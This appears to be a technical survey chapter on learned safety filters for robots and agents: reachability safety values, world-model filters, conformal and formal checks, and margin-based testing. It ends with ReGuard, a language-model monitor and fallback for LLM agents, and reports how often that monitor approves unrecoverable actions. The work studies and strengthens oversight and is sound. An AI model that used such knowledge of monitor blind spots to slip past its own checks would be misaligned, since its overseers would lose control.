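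The method assumes that each control acts on the system in proportion to its setting. Under this assumption, extreme settings are optimal in continuous time, but not always when the controller acts in steps. On a narrow ridge, for example, steering hard to either side leads off the edge. When there is no opponent or disturbance, considering only extreme settings can only make states look less safe than they are, although errors in the network can make them look more or less safe.

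The largest benchmark has 80 state variables. One of them, which nobody controls, influences the other 79, each of which has its own control. The method's false-positive rate, the share of unsafe states that it classified as safe, was 2.1%. DeepReachMPC, a successor of DeepReach, had the same rate, and a reinforcement-learning method had 25.6%. So both of the better methods can train a network with 80 inputs, far more than a grid could handle. But this system has no disturbances, and it can be split into small parts, which is how Feng and colleagues know the correct answers. The result is weak evidence about systems in which all 80 variables affect one another.

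A problem with only ten variables was much harder for the older methods, because the need to plan ahead mattered more than the number of variables. Two cars have to pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road within eight seconds, and one must give way early. From ordinary starting positions, DeepReachMPC succeeded 2.5% of the time, the reinforcement-learning method 3.5%, and Feng and colleagues' new method 99.7%. When they used a single network for the whole eight seconds instead of one per time window, its success rate fell to 9.3%.

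Their racing experiment has 16,390 inputs, of which 16,384 are the pixels of a black-and-white map of the track around the car. The network learned to read the map well enough to drive on three new tracks, but the dynamics are still those of one simulated car with seven physical variables and two controls. With the safety filter, the car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds on either familiar or new tracks, compared with collision rates of 56% and 48% without it. By the rule of three, 50 trials without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

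The network can also be more accurate than a grid solver. In a four-dimensional game in which a vehicle avoids a hostile pedestrian, a grid solver classified 1,569 of 20,000 tested states as safe but failed when started from them, while the network did so for 206. Feng and colleagues attribute the grid solver's mistakes to numerical errors where the value changes sharply. A grid solution is therefore not necessarily a reliable standard for judging a network.

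### Safety values inside a world model

All of these solvers need equations of motion or a simulator. A robot arm that has to reach past a vase using only its cameras may have neither. A world model, a network that learns to predict future observations from past observations and actions, can take their place. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the parts fit together.

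An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one, an action, and usually some history. A failure classifier trained on labelled images gives a positive score to acceptable states and a negative score to failures. The learner then applies the discounted safety Bellman equation to transitions predicted by the model, using the classifier's score as the failure margin.

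The robot can practise recovering inside the learned world model, although the training recordings must still include some real failures. During operation, a safety filter predicts the state that the robot's next action would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a policy that maximises the value takes over.

Tabbara and colleagues train the classifier to score acceptable images above one fixed level and failures below another, with an extra penalty meant to keep the change between them smooth, so its scores are not distances. If the score still stays nearly constant until the failure, discounting makes a state look safe when failure is unavoidable but far off.

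The parts also depend on one another. Tabbara and colleagues found that adjusting the encoder while training the filter made the filter much better at avoiding collisions. But this changes what the numbers in z mean, so the existing transition model no longer fits. Looking ahead with a world model seemed to work better than scoring the action directly, but only when the encoder was well suited to prediction.

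Checking such a filter is difficult because a task that needs a world model usually has no exact solution to compare it with. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, began with a task that doesn't need one: a simulated car avoiding a fixed obstacle. They compared the filter with a grid solution and with a learned filter that had access to the car's true state. The second comparison helps show which errors come from working from images and which any learned value would have.

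*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) makes the same comparison for simulated robot arms. Its filter learns by trial and error in a simulator and has no world model, but it also works on a latent state. That state combines camera images with a written constraint such as "avoid the milk box", so the failure set can change without retraining. In a table-wiping task, the arm hit a forbidden object in 84% of the 50 scenes without a filter. Separate filters for each object reduced this to 18% when given the objects' true positions, but only to 58% when working from images. A single filter for all the constraints reduced it to 48% with true positions and 72% with images.

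In a block-moving task, the single filter did respond to the wording of the constraint. When Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards one of two objects, the arm touched the object named in the constraint in 26% of runs and the other object in 74%. With objects that were not in the training data, the rates were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

They also tested whether existing vision-language models could replace the failure classifier. Eleven models each classified 250 images of failures and 250 of acceptable states. The most accurate, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly identified 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the acceptable states, while two others identified none of the failures. Newer models may do better. When a classifier misses failures, the value calculation starts from a failure set that is too small, and more accurate predictions of the future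 cannot correct that.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) measured how much a world model adds to a safety filter for walking robots. The robot, a Unitree G1, had to walk to a target without hitting a bin, using a camera, LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both. In the table of collision rates, the second figure in each pair is for a filter that used a world model to look one step ahead.

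| Sensors | Simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 30%, 27% | 80%, 80% | 50%, 40% |
| LiDAR | 20%, 23% | 30%, 20% | 10%, 10% |
| Both | 18%, 19% | 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% |

The choice of sensor made far more difference than the world model. Each result on the real robot comes from ten runs, so 50% and 40% differ by one collision. One step of prediction may add little to a value function that already estimates the long-term result of an action. The robot has 29 joints, but the filter sets only its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, while a separate controller keeps it upright. The experiment therefore tests obstacle avoidance but not whether such a filter could detect when a fall has become unavoidable.

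### When the world model is wrong

A network that learns safety values from a world model's simulations also learns the model's errors. If the model was trained only on dry-road braking, for example, the network would give the braking car its dry-road safety value of 10 m even on a wet road, where the true value is −12.5 m. Learning can make such errors worse because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions, which favours whichever action the model overestimates most. The error then spreads to earlier states.

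In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show that the usual warning signs can miss errors in a learned world model. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. A basic latent filter failed to prevent a crash. So did ACoFi, which becomes more cautious when the value function disagrees with its own training target. That disagreement stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both numbers came from the same wrong model.

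UNISafe, a filter that Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy published in 2025, trains several prediction networks and treats a state as unsafe if their predictions differ too much. In the slippery zone, the networks made the same wrong prediction. The differences between their predictions were no larger than outside the zone and stayed below the alarm level until the crash.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. If ẑₜ is the predicted latent state and zₜ is the one that the encoder infers from the new image, the error is

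eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

The filter then assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by a similar amount. It searches all latent states within a radius q of the prediction and uses the lowest value it finds:

V̄(ẑₜ₊₁) = min { V(z) : ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ q }

The radius is a percentile of the errors so far, starting at the 80th in the experiments. The percentile rises by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point each time one doesn't, so the changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. Cao and Bansal use earlier runs to set an upper limit on the radius, which keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to anything real. At the start, when there are few errors to go by, the filter uses that limit as its radius. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

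In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of them failures. In one run, the basic filter stepped in only after the vase had tilted past its point of no return, whereas the new filter acted earlier and the arm finished the task. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures. Cao and Bansal then made the model's predictions worse by changing its time step or feeding it old images. With these worse predictions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but often because it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the arm stalled. The arm completed the task most often with the new filter.

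Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each filter under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would have missed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best. With its search, the new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 18, which was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

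The method comes with a guarantee, but it concerns prediction errors, not failures. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

where T is the number of steps, α is the target share, λ sets how fast the percentile adapts, and α_traj and α_cal are tolerances used to set the upper limit. With the settings for the real arm, this comes to 0.45 + 17/T with probability at least 75%. Over 150 steps, or ten seconds, the error could exceed the radius more than half the time without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones, which may be false once the filter starts to intervene.

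Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive. It can correct an error only after the error appears in an observation, but the safety value depends on actions the agent may not have tried yet. For example, a model trained on dry roads may perfectly predict the motion of a car travelling at a constant 20 m/s on a wet road. The first error then appears when the car brakes. If the filter relies on the dry-road value and waits to brake until the car is 40 m from the wall, the car needs 62.5 m to stop on the wet road.

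### States that look alike

Even with a perfect transition model, the safety value can be uncertain because the sensors may not record everything that matters. A photograph of the braking car 30 m from the wall looks the same whether the car is moving at 10 m/s or 20 m/s. The safety value is 20 m at the lower speed and −10 m at the higher speed, so the two states lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

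Suppose 70% of such photographs show the slower car. A filter that receives only the photograph must treat both cars alike. If it always lets them continue, it makes a false-safe error 30% of the time, and if it always intervenes, 70% of its interventions are unnecessary. A network that minimises its squared error would learn the average, 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 m, and would therefore classify the doomed car as safe, however many such photographs it was trained on.

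A second photograph a moment later would reveal the speed. *CrossSafe* instead adds the measured velocity of every part of the robot to features from a single observation. Cao and Bansal's encoder combines each new image with the prediction from the previous step, which can carry forward information about motion. Averaging recent frames, as Li does with the last ten, discards their order, so the average is the same whether the robot is approaching the bin or backing away from it.

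The missing information can be outside the sensor's view. In the block-stacking task of Tabbara and colleagues, the safety policy sometimes moved the arm out of view of the main camera, so the filter could no longer assess the arm's position properly. Feng and colleagues chose a map for their racing car because a LiDAR scan cannot show what lies behind a sharp bend. The map covers a larger area as the car speeds up, because a faster car needs more distance to stop.

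Past observations don't help an agent distinguish between two states if they would have been the same in both. The agent may then be at risk even if each state is viable, because the action that saves it in one may be fatal in the other, as with the two tunnels in Moldovan and Abbeel's example. Sometimes the agent can act to find out which state it is in. A driver who doesn't know whether the road is wet can tap the brakes, but at 20 m/s the driver has to do this more than 62.5 m from the wall, even if the road turns out to be dry.

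## Checking a learned boundary for errors

If a learned safety value is too high, the network may classify a doomed state as recoverable, and a safety filter that relies on it will miss the last chance to recover. The network may also classify a recoverable state as doomed if the value is too low, and the filter will then stop the agent unnecessarily. A low average error during training does not rule out either error, because a network can be accurate almost everywhere and still be badly wrong in one small region of the state space. Testers therefore check the finished network separately.

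### Checking by simulation

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) describes a check that works for any learned value that comes with a recovery policy. The tester picks a level δ and draws N states at random from S, the set of all states whose learned value is above δ. The tester then runs the recovery policy from each state in a simulator and counts the failures, k. A run may fail only because the policy was poor, so counting every failure as an unsafe state can overstate the danger but not understate it.

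If more than a share ε of S were unsafe, k or fewer failures would be unlikely. The tester can state with confidence 1 − β that the unsafe share is at most ε if

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With no failures, only the first term remains, and the condition becomes

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the required number of runs is 13.8155 / 0.0010005, which rounds up to 13,809. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on a policy's success rate after repeated failures from one state, but here it applies to a whole region. Raising the confidence by lowering β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of runs, while lowering ε to 0.0001 multiplies it by ten.

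If one of the 13,809 runs fails, the limit on the unsafe share rises from 0.1% to 0.12% at the same confidence. Ten failures would raise it to 0.25%. To get back to 0.1%, the tester can do more runs, about 16,700 in total with one failure or 34,400 with ten. The tester can instead raise δ, which shrinks the set.

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) describes an earlier method that always shrinks the learned safe set. The tester finds the highest learned value among the starting states that failed, discards every state at or below that value, and draws a fresh sample from the rest, repeating until a round has no failures. Each extra round is another chance to pass by luck, so a tester who plans up to ten rounds should divide β by ten, which requires about 2,300 more runs per round in the example above.

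A single failure with a high learned value can make this method discard a large region. Lin and Bansal show this with three simulated cars that must avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. The set that passed with no failures covered 56% of the state space, with at most 0.001% of the set unsafe. Allowing some failures enlarged the set to 81% of the state space but raised the limit on its unsafe share to 0.026%.

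They also retrain the network to predict what happens when the recovery policy takes over, weighting optimistic errors 1,000 times as heavily as cautious ones. The table shows the share of the state space that passed the check before and after retraining, with ε = 0.0001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
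| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| The same rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

In the last task, the set did not pass at any level δ with the original network. The recovery policy was the same before and after, and it landed the rocket safely from nearly all of the 19%. The failure therefore came from the learned value, which ranked the states so badly that no cut-off could separate the good ones from the bad.

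Lin and Bansal derive the same condition in two ways. The first uses scenario optimisation, a branch of control theory that imposes a requirement on a random sample of cases instead of on every possible case. The second uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's errors on held-out examples to limit its errors on new ones. Conformal guarantees are often averages. After 13,809 runs without a failure, the chance that a newly drawn state leads to a failure is at most 1 in 13,810, averaged over all the samples that could have been drawn. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is weaker, but it applies to the particular set that the tester has checked, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

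### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from S in the same way as the test states, if the same policy then runs from that state in the same simulator for the same length of time. But agents do not choose their states at random, and a safety filter usually takes over at the edge of S, where errors are most likely.

The braking car shows how much this can matter. Suppose the tester evenly samples speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 m, and the learned boundary is 7 cm too close to the wall at every speed. Only about 0.08% of the states in the set are unsafe, so with enough runs the set passes a check with a limit of 0.1%. But every state in which the filter has to act is unsafe, so an agent that drives at a constant speed until the filter brakes at the learned boundary will hit the wall every time, at about 0.8 m/s.

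*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), a paper on robots that interact with people, gives the same caveat about its own conformal guarantees. They are "distributional rather than worst-case", and may no longer hold if the robot's behaviour changes which situations arise. A tester can reduce the problem by starting the runs from states in which the filter took over, but must then repeat the check whenever the agent changes.

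A filter can also have a low error rate overall but a high one in rare configurations. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball that a planner steers through a maze with one randomly placed block. Their filter had to refuse any push after which the ball would touch a wall or the block even if it braked. They set the filter to accept at most 2% of these hazardous pushes. One version, which used a latent state that did not record the block's position, accepted 1.8% of them overall but 15.3% of those that were hazardous only because of the block.

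If the environment differs from the simulator, such as when the road is wet but the simulator models a dry one, the check is invalid no matter how many runs the tester does. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples, and points out that calibration data from the old conditions can't simply be reused. If the simulator is a learned world model, its errors carry over into the check.

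### Adjusting the filter during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, compares each prediction with what happens next and adjusts the margin for error, without assuming that new data resemble old data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) builds this method into ACoFi, one of the filters that Cao and Bansal later tested in their slippery zone.

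Before each action a in state s, the network estimates its safety value, Q(s, a). One step later, the filter uses the new observation to compute the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation, R, and records how far the estimate was too high, max{Q − R, 0}. An allowance q covers all but a share αₜ of these past errors. The agent's own policy stays in control only if

Q(s, a) ≥ q + γc + (1 − γ)h(s)

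where c is the lowest acceptable safety value, h is the failure margin and γ is the discount factor. Otherwise, the learned recovery policy takes over. After each step, the filter updates the share:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − eₜ)

where α is the target share, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. An unexpectedly large error lowers αₜ, so the allowance grows and the filter steps in sooner.

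Over T steps, the share of errors that exceed the allowance differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

With α and α₁ at 0.2, λ = 0.05 and T = 600, the difference is at most 2.8 percentage points, so the allowance is too small on at most 22.8% of steps. This bound holds even if the environment changes, but it limits errors in learned values, not crashes, and one badly timed error can cause a crash. ACoFi also misses any mistake that Q and R share, as it did in the slippery zone. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and do not assume that the recovery policy is safe.

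The tests of ACoFi used a simulated car that navigates from overhead images. In training, the car moved at a constant speed and steered exactly as commanded. Some of the tests added random changes to the speed, the steering, or both. Each figure in the table is the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned safety value was too low.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
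|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached its goal five times in every run. ACoFi used the recovery policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold.

Filtering reduced the number of goals reached much more in a harder task, where a car has to avoid fixed and movable obstacles. Without a filter, the car reached 5.9 goals per run and spent 287 of 1,000 steps in states whose learned values were unsafe. A fixed threshold cut the unsafe steps to 140 and the goals to 1.2 per run. ACoFi with α = 0.1 cut them to 20 and 0.8. All these counts use the network's own values, so they show that ACoFi kept the car within the learned boundary more of the time, but not whether that boundary is correct.

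### Learning from the safe side

Another response is to train the network so that its remaining errors fall on the cautious side. Ordinary training doesn't favour either side, because a solver such as DeepReach penalises deviations from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation in either direction.

Jang and Xiao (2026) show in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that a learned function can fit the equation almost perfectly and still overestimate safety. The true safety value often has sharp creases, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and the equation does not apply in the usual way there. Jang and Xiao prove that a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except on such creases, and starts from the correct failure margin, is never below the true safety value but may be above it. The proof covers tasks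 that only involve avoiding failure, with no disturbances.

Their network instead learns a subsolution, a function W that meets two conditions:

- W is never greater than the failure margin
- wherever W is zero or more, some action keeps it from falling

If a run starts with W ≥ 0, the agent can keep W ≥ 0, which also keeps the failure margin at or above zero. Every state with W ≥ 0 is therefore safe.

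For the braking car, W = d − v²/8 meets both conditions. It is never greater than the distance d, and under full braking it rises by 0.25v per second. It is also cautious, allowing 50 m to stop from 20 m/s when the car needs only 40 m. The function d − v²/12 allows only 33 m. It fails the second condition because it falls by 0.17v per second even under full braking. We can therefore detect this false-safe error without knowing the true safety value.

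Many functions meet the conditions, including useless ones that are negative everywhere. Training therefore raises W as far as possible while penalising any state where W would decrease even under the best action. The true safety value is the upper limit of all subsolutions on the safe set, so in principle the learned set can grow to fill the safe set without going past it. The network's structure enforces the first condition, apart from a slight smoothing of the margin. The second condition is only a training target, so a search finds the worst violations and feeds them back into training. This reduced the share of violating points in a held-out sample from 0.22% to 0.08%.

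Jang and Xiao also wanted one network to work with any arrangement of obstacles. If the margin is capped at 0.2 and the robot can travel only 0.6 in the one second the calculation covers, an obstacle more than 0.8 away can't affect the result. The network's input therefore includes only nearby obstacles, represented as up to six discs. If there are more, the method replaces pairs of discs with larger ones that cover both, which can make a safe state look unsafe but not the reverse. The method requires known dynamics that are the same in every position and direction.

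For a simulated car with three state variables, Jang and Xiao could compare the results with a grid solution. In nine settings with no more than six discs nearby, their network correctly labeled between 96.7% and 99.9% of the safe set as safe. It produced no false-safe states, within the accuracy of the grid, and no collisions. Each of the six other methods had false-safe states or collisions in at least one setting. When Jang and Xiao trained their network only to satisfy the equation, it missed 0.7% of the safe set instead of 0.9%, but 0.14% of its runs ended in a collision.

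Three more crowded settings caused failures. In one cluttered scene, the network classified 784 unsafe grid points as safe, all of them near merged discs larger than any in its training data. A check at run time can flag such inputs. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, where no grid solution exists, 0.004% to 0.16% of runs with the subsolution network ended in a collision, compared with 0.05% to 0.60% for a network trained on the equation. With dense obstacles, however, the subsolution network classified only 79% of the known safe states as safe, compared with 99% for the other network.

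Jang and Xiao do not claim that their network is formally sound, so it still needs a check. They checked every network with Lin and Bansal's 2022 method, using 75,683 runs per round. In the cluttered setting, the check cut the claimed share of the safe set from 55–99% to 21–75% for the six other methods, while the subsolution network kept 90%. Optimistic errors also make a learned set larger, so a large set is a poor sign of quality until it has passed a check.

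### Proving the network correct

Formal verification covers all states, including rare ones and those an agent steers into, whereas simulation only samples them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search a whole region for any state that breaks one of two rules. Every state in the learned set must satisfy the safety constraint, and a fixed backup policy must lead from it to another state in the set. The solver either finds a counterexample, which goes back into training, or proves that none exists.

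Tests of this method covered five systems with two to six state variables, using networks with two layers of 32 units. The final proof took between 3 and 70 seconds. For a pendulum, the certified set contained 97% of the states from which the backup policy stays safe for 100 steps. The share was 95% for a wheeled robot, 70% for a robot arm, 62% for a model racing car and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart.

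The robot arm example also shows how easily random sampling can miss errors. When Clement and colleagues looked for counterexamples by sampling states uniformly at random, they had no certificate after 5,000 rounds of training. When they first located whole regions of errors and sampled inside those, they got one after about 2,100 rounds.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a limit on the size of the error instead. If the network deviates from the correct final values by at most ε₁ and from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation by at most ε₂, its value at time t is within

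ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

of the true one, where T is the final time. A tester can then subtract this amount from every learned value. For a system with only a position and a velocity, and a network of 16 units, proving an error limit of 0.30 took 23 minutes and tightening it to 0.243 took another 92 minutes for the last proof alone. That is still a coarse limit, because the function that defines the starting set has a depth of only 0.5. Solanki and colleagues say that the solver restricts the size of the network in practice.

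A proof also depends on a description of the system. Clement and colleagues verify their sets against a small network that imitates the real dynamics, and their guarantee assumes that the network matches those dynamics exactly inside the set. A proof that assumes dry-road braking would be just as wrong on a wet road as 13,809 simulated runs that assume it. For small systems with trusted equations, a proof is stronger because it shows that no part of the set is unsafe. Of the two, only simulation currently extends to large networks, and the number of runs it needs depends on ε and β, not on the number of units.

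### The price of caution

Any filter can avoid false-safe errors by refusing everything. Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions a filter refuses as the limit on these errors becomes stricter. They gave each action a danger score, set a threshold at one of the lowest scores among 598 hazardous actions, and refused every action that scored at or above it. For a 2% limit, the threshold was the eleventh lowest score. The table shows the share of safe actions refused when the filter used either the planner's own latent state or one from a separate encoder trained to recognise hazards.

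| Hazards the filter may accept | Planner's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The filter that uses the planner's latent state gives worse results at strict limits because that state does not record the block, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the safety encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs.

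Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With a 2% limit and its own latent state, it collided in only 4% of episodes. But it reached only 39% of the goals, because the filter's refusals stopped the ball before it could get there. With the safety encoder, it again reached 72% of the goals, and 7% of episodes ended in a collision.

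Excess caution also distorts a test in which nobody intervenes. Lin and Bansal's methods raise δ for the whole set at once, so one false-safe error can move the boundary in places where it was accurate. In a deliberately undertrained network for a single car, most errors occurred near one heading, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. Correcting ten groups of states separately made the recovered set 35% larger.

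Suppose an error elsewhere makes a tester raise δ by 5 m for the braking car. At 20 m/s, the learned boundary is then 45 m from the wall instead of 40 m. An agent that always brakes fully from 42 m stops 2 m short of the wall every time, but it looks reckless because the tester wrongly records that it passed a point of no return on every run. The tester records no crossings for a less capable agent that brakes at 4 m/s² from 60 m.

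A tester can look for this kind of error by starting runs from states the network classifies as doomed. Each recovery proves one classification wrong, so the error rate among the tested states is at least the share of runs that recover.

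## Testing how much margin an agent keeps

Starting recovery runs from chosen states can expose errors in a learned boundary. It can also show how close an agent came to a point of no return in runs that ended well, which a failure rate doesn't measure. An agent that finishes 99 runs in 100 without a crash may have kept a wide margin in all 99, or it may have avoided a crash in many of them only by luck.

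### Recovery attempts from saved states

Before the agent starts, the tester chooses the failure set, the horizon (how long each recovery attempt may last) and the permitted means of recovery, including who may take over and how quickly. A tester who chose these after seeing the runs could make almost any agent look safe.

Suppose an agent drives the braking car at 20 m/s towards a closed gate. Failure means touching the gate, and each recovery attempt lasts until the car has stopped or crashed. The tester permits three kinds of recovery:

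- the agent, when told to stop, brakes at 4 m/s²
- the best known recovery policy brakes at 5 m/s² at once
- a remote operator also brakes at 5 m/s², but needs a second to react, during which the car keeps its speed

While the agent drives, the test software saves the state every half-second. The saved state has to be complete, including the agent's memory. To check this, the tester can restore a state, repeat the original actions and see whether the car ends up in the same place. The table shows what happens if the agent doesn't brake and each recovery starts from a saved state.

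| Distance from the gate | Remote operator | Agent | Best known policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 55 m | Crashes | Stops | Stops |
| 45 m | Crashes | Crashes | Stops |
| 35 m | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes |

The car passed its point of no return between 45 m and 35 m from the gate. The best policy's last chance came at 40 m, and the operator's came one second earlier, at 60 m. The operator here replaces the agent rather than adding an option, so a slow operator can do worse than the agent alone.

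Saving the state ten times a second would narrow the interval to 2 m but produce five times as many states to test. In a deterministic system, a recovery from one saved state proves that every earlier state in the run was recoverable, because the agent's actions lead from the earlier states to the later one. The tester can therefore start with the last save, work backwards and stop at the first success. A binary search is faster, needing about 10 attempts for 1,000 saves. But if the recovery policy misses a possible recovery, the binary search moves to earlier states and may never test the later ones.

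*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar procedure. A search program looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. This sequence passes through boundary states, where a wrong action can lead to failure. The tester replays the sequence up to one of these states, or slightly before or after it, and then lets the agent act for a fixed number of steps. In a deterministic system, the rest of the sequence proves that a way out existed, so a crash is the agent's fault. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cautions that this method may miss some safety problems in more complex environments.

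### Two agents with the same failure rate

Four results describe the margin that an agent keeps:

- **Lowest margin:** the lowest safety value that the agent reaches in each run.
- **Time near the boundary:** the share of time that the agent spends with little margin left. The tester has to define "little" beforehand, for example as less than the slowest permitted helper needs.
- **Crossings without visible failure:** the number of runs in which the agent passes a point of no return but no failure appears in the record. This happens if the run ends too early. If the surroundings can change by chance, it also happens when the agent leaves itself no way to avoid the worst case and the worst case doesn't occur.
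- **Recovery gap:** the share of saved states from which the best known policy recovers, minus the share from which the agent does.

The figures in the next table are invented. Two agents each drive towards the gate 1,000 times. The gate usually opens before the car arrives, but it stays shut in 25 of every 1,000 runs. The safety value is for the worst case, in which the gate stays shut. From each run, the tester saves the state with the lowest safety value and starts the three recovery attempts there, keeping the gate shut.

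| Invented results from 1,000 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Median of the lowest safety values | 12 m | 1 m |
| Time spent past the operator's last chance | 6% | 31% |
| Crossings without a crash | 0 | 390 |
| Recoveries by the best known policy | 990 | 600 |
| Recoveries by the agent | 940 | 310 |
| Recoveries by the remote operator | 620 | 40 |

Both agents crash in 10 of 1,000 runs. Agent A always waits for the gate to open, and all ten of its crashes are into a gatepost. Agent B drives past the last point at which it could stop in 400 runs. The gate opens in time in 390 of those runs, and B crashes in the other 10. If the gate became less reliable and stayed shut in 100 of 1,000 runs, B would crash about 40 times, while A would still crash about 10 times.

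The recovery gap is 5 percentage points for A and 29 for B. Training B to brake harder could close its gap, but wouldn't help in the 400 runs where it reached a state that even the best known policy couldn't recover from. To avoid those states, B has to start braking earlier. The last row shows that the operator could have rescued B from only 40 of its 1,000 worst moments, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on a human supervisor.

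### ReGuard: recovery for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to agents that run on language models. The usual safety filter for such an agent blocks a dangerous output without replacing it. That doesn't help if the agent is steering a moving car, because doing nothing can also cause a crash.

The ReGuard filter combines a monitor with a fallback policy. The monitor estimates the safety value of each action the agent proposes, and the fallback policy replaces the actions the monitor rejects. Both come from one language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained with a discounted safety Bellman equation. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings, so the same filter can protect different agents.

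In the driving task, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles. Every half-second, the model reads a description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road is a failure. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a benchmark filter that had the same kind of training but received the car's true position and heading as numbers. The table shows the results when each model chose every action. The remaining runs neither reached the goal nor failed.

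| Model | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the benchmark, even though it had to work from text. The benchmark is also a learned policy, so it may have failed from some starting states where a better driver would have reached the goal.

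Pandya and colleagues tested the monitor by checking whether ReGuard's fallback could keep the car safe after each proposed action. The monitor approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback succeeded (a true-positive rate of 0.99), but it also approved 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed (a true-negative rate of 0.56).

Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The monitor did much better when they compared it with the benchmark. It rejected only 1% of the actions that the best recovery policy could have recovered from, and it nearly always matched the benchmark on which states were safe. The monitor had apparently learned something close to the best policy's safety value, but what happened to the car depended on the fallback's safety value, which was lower.

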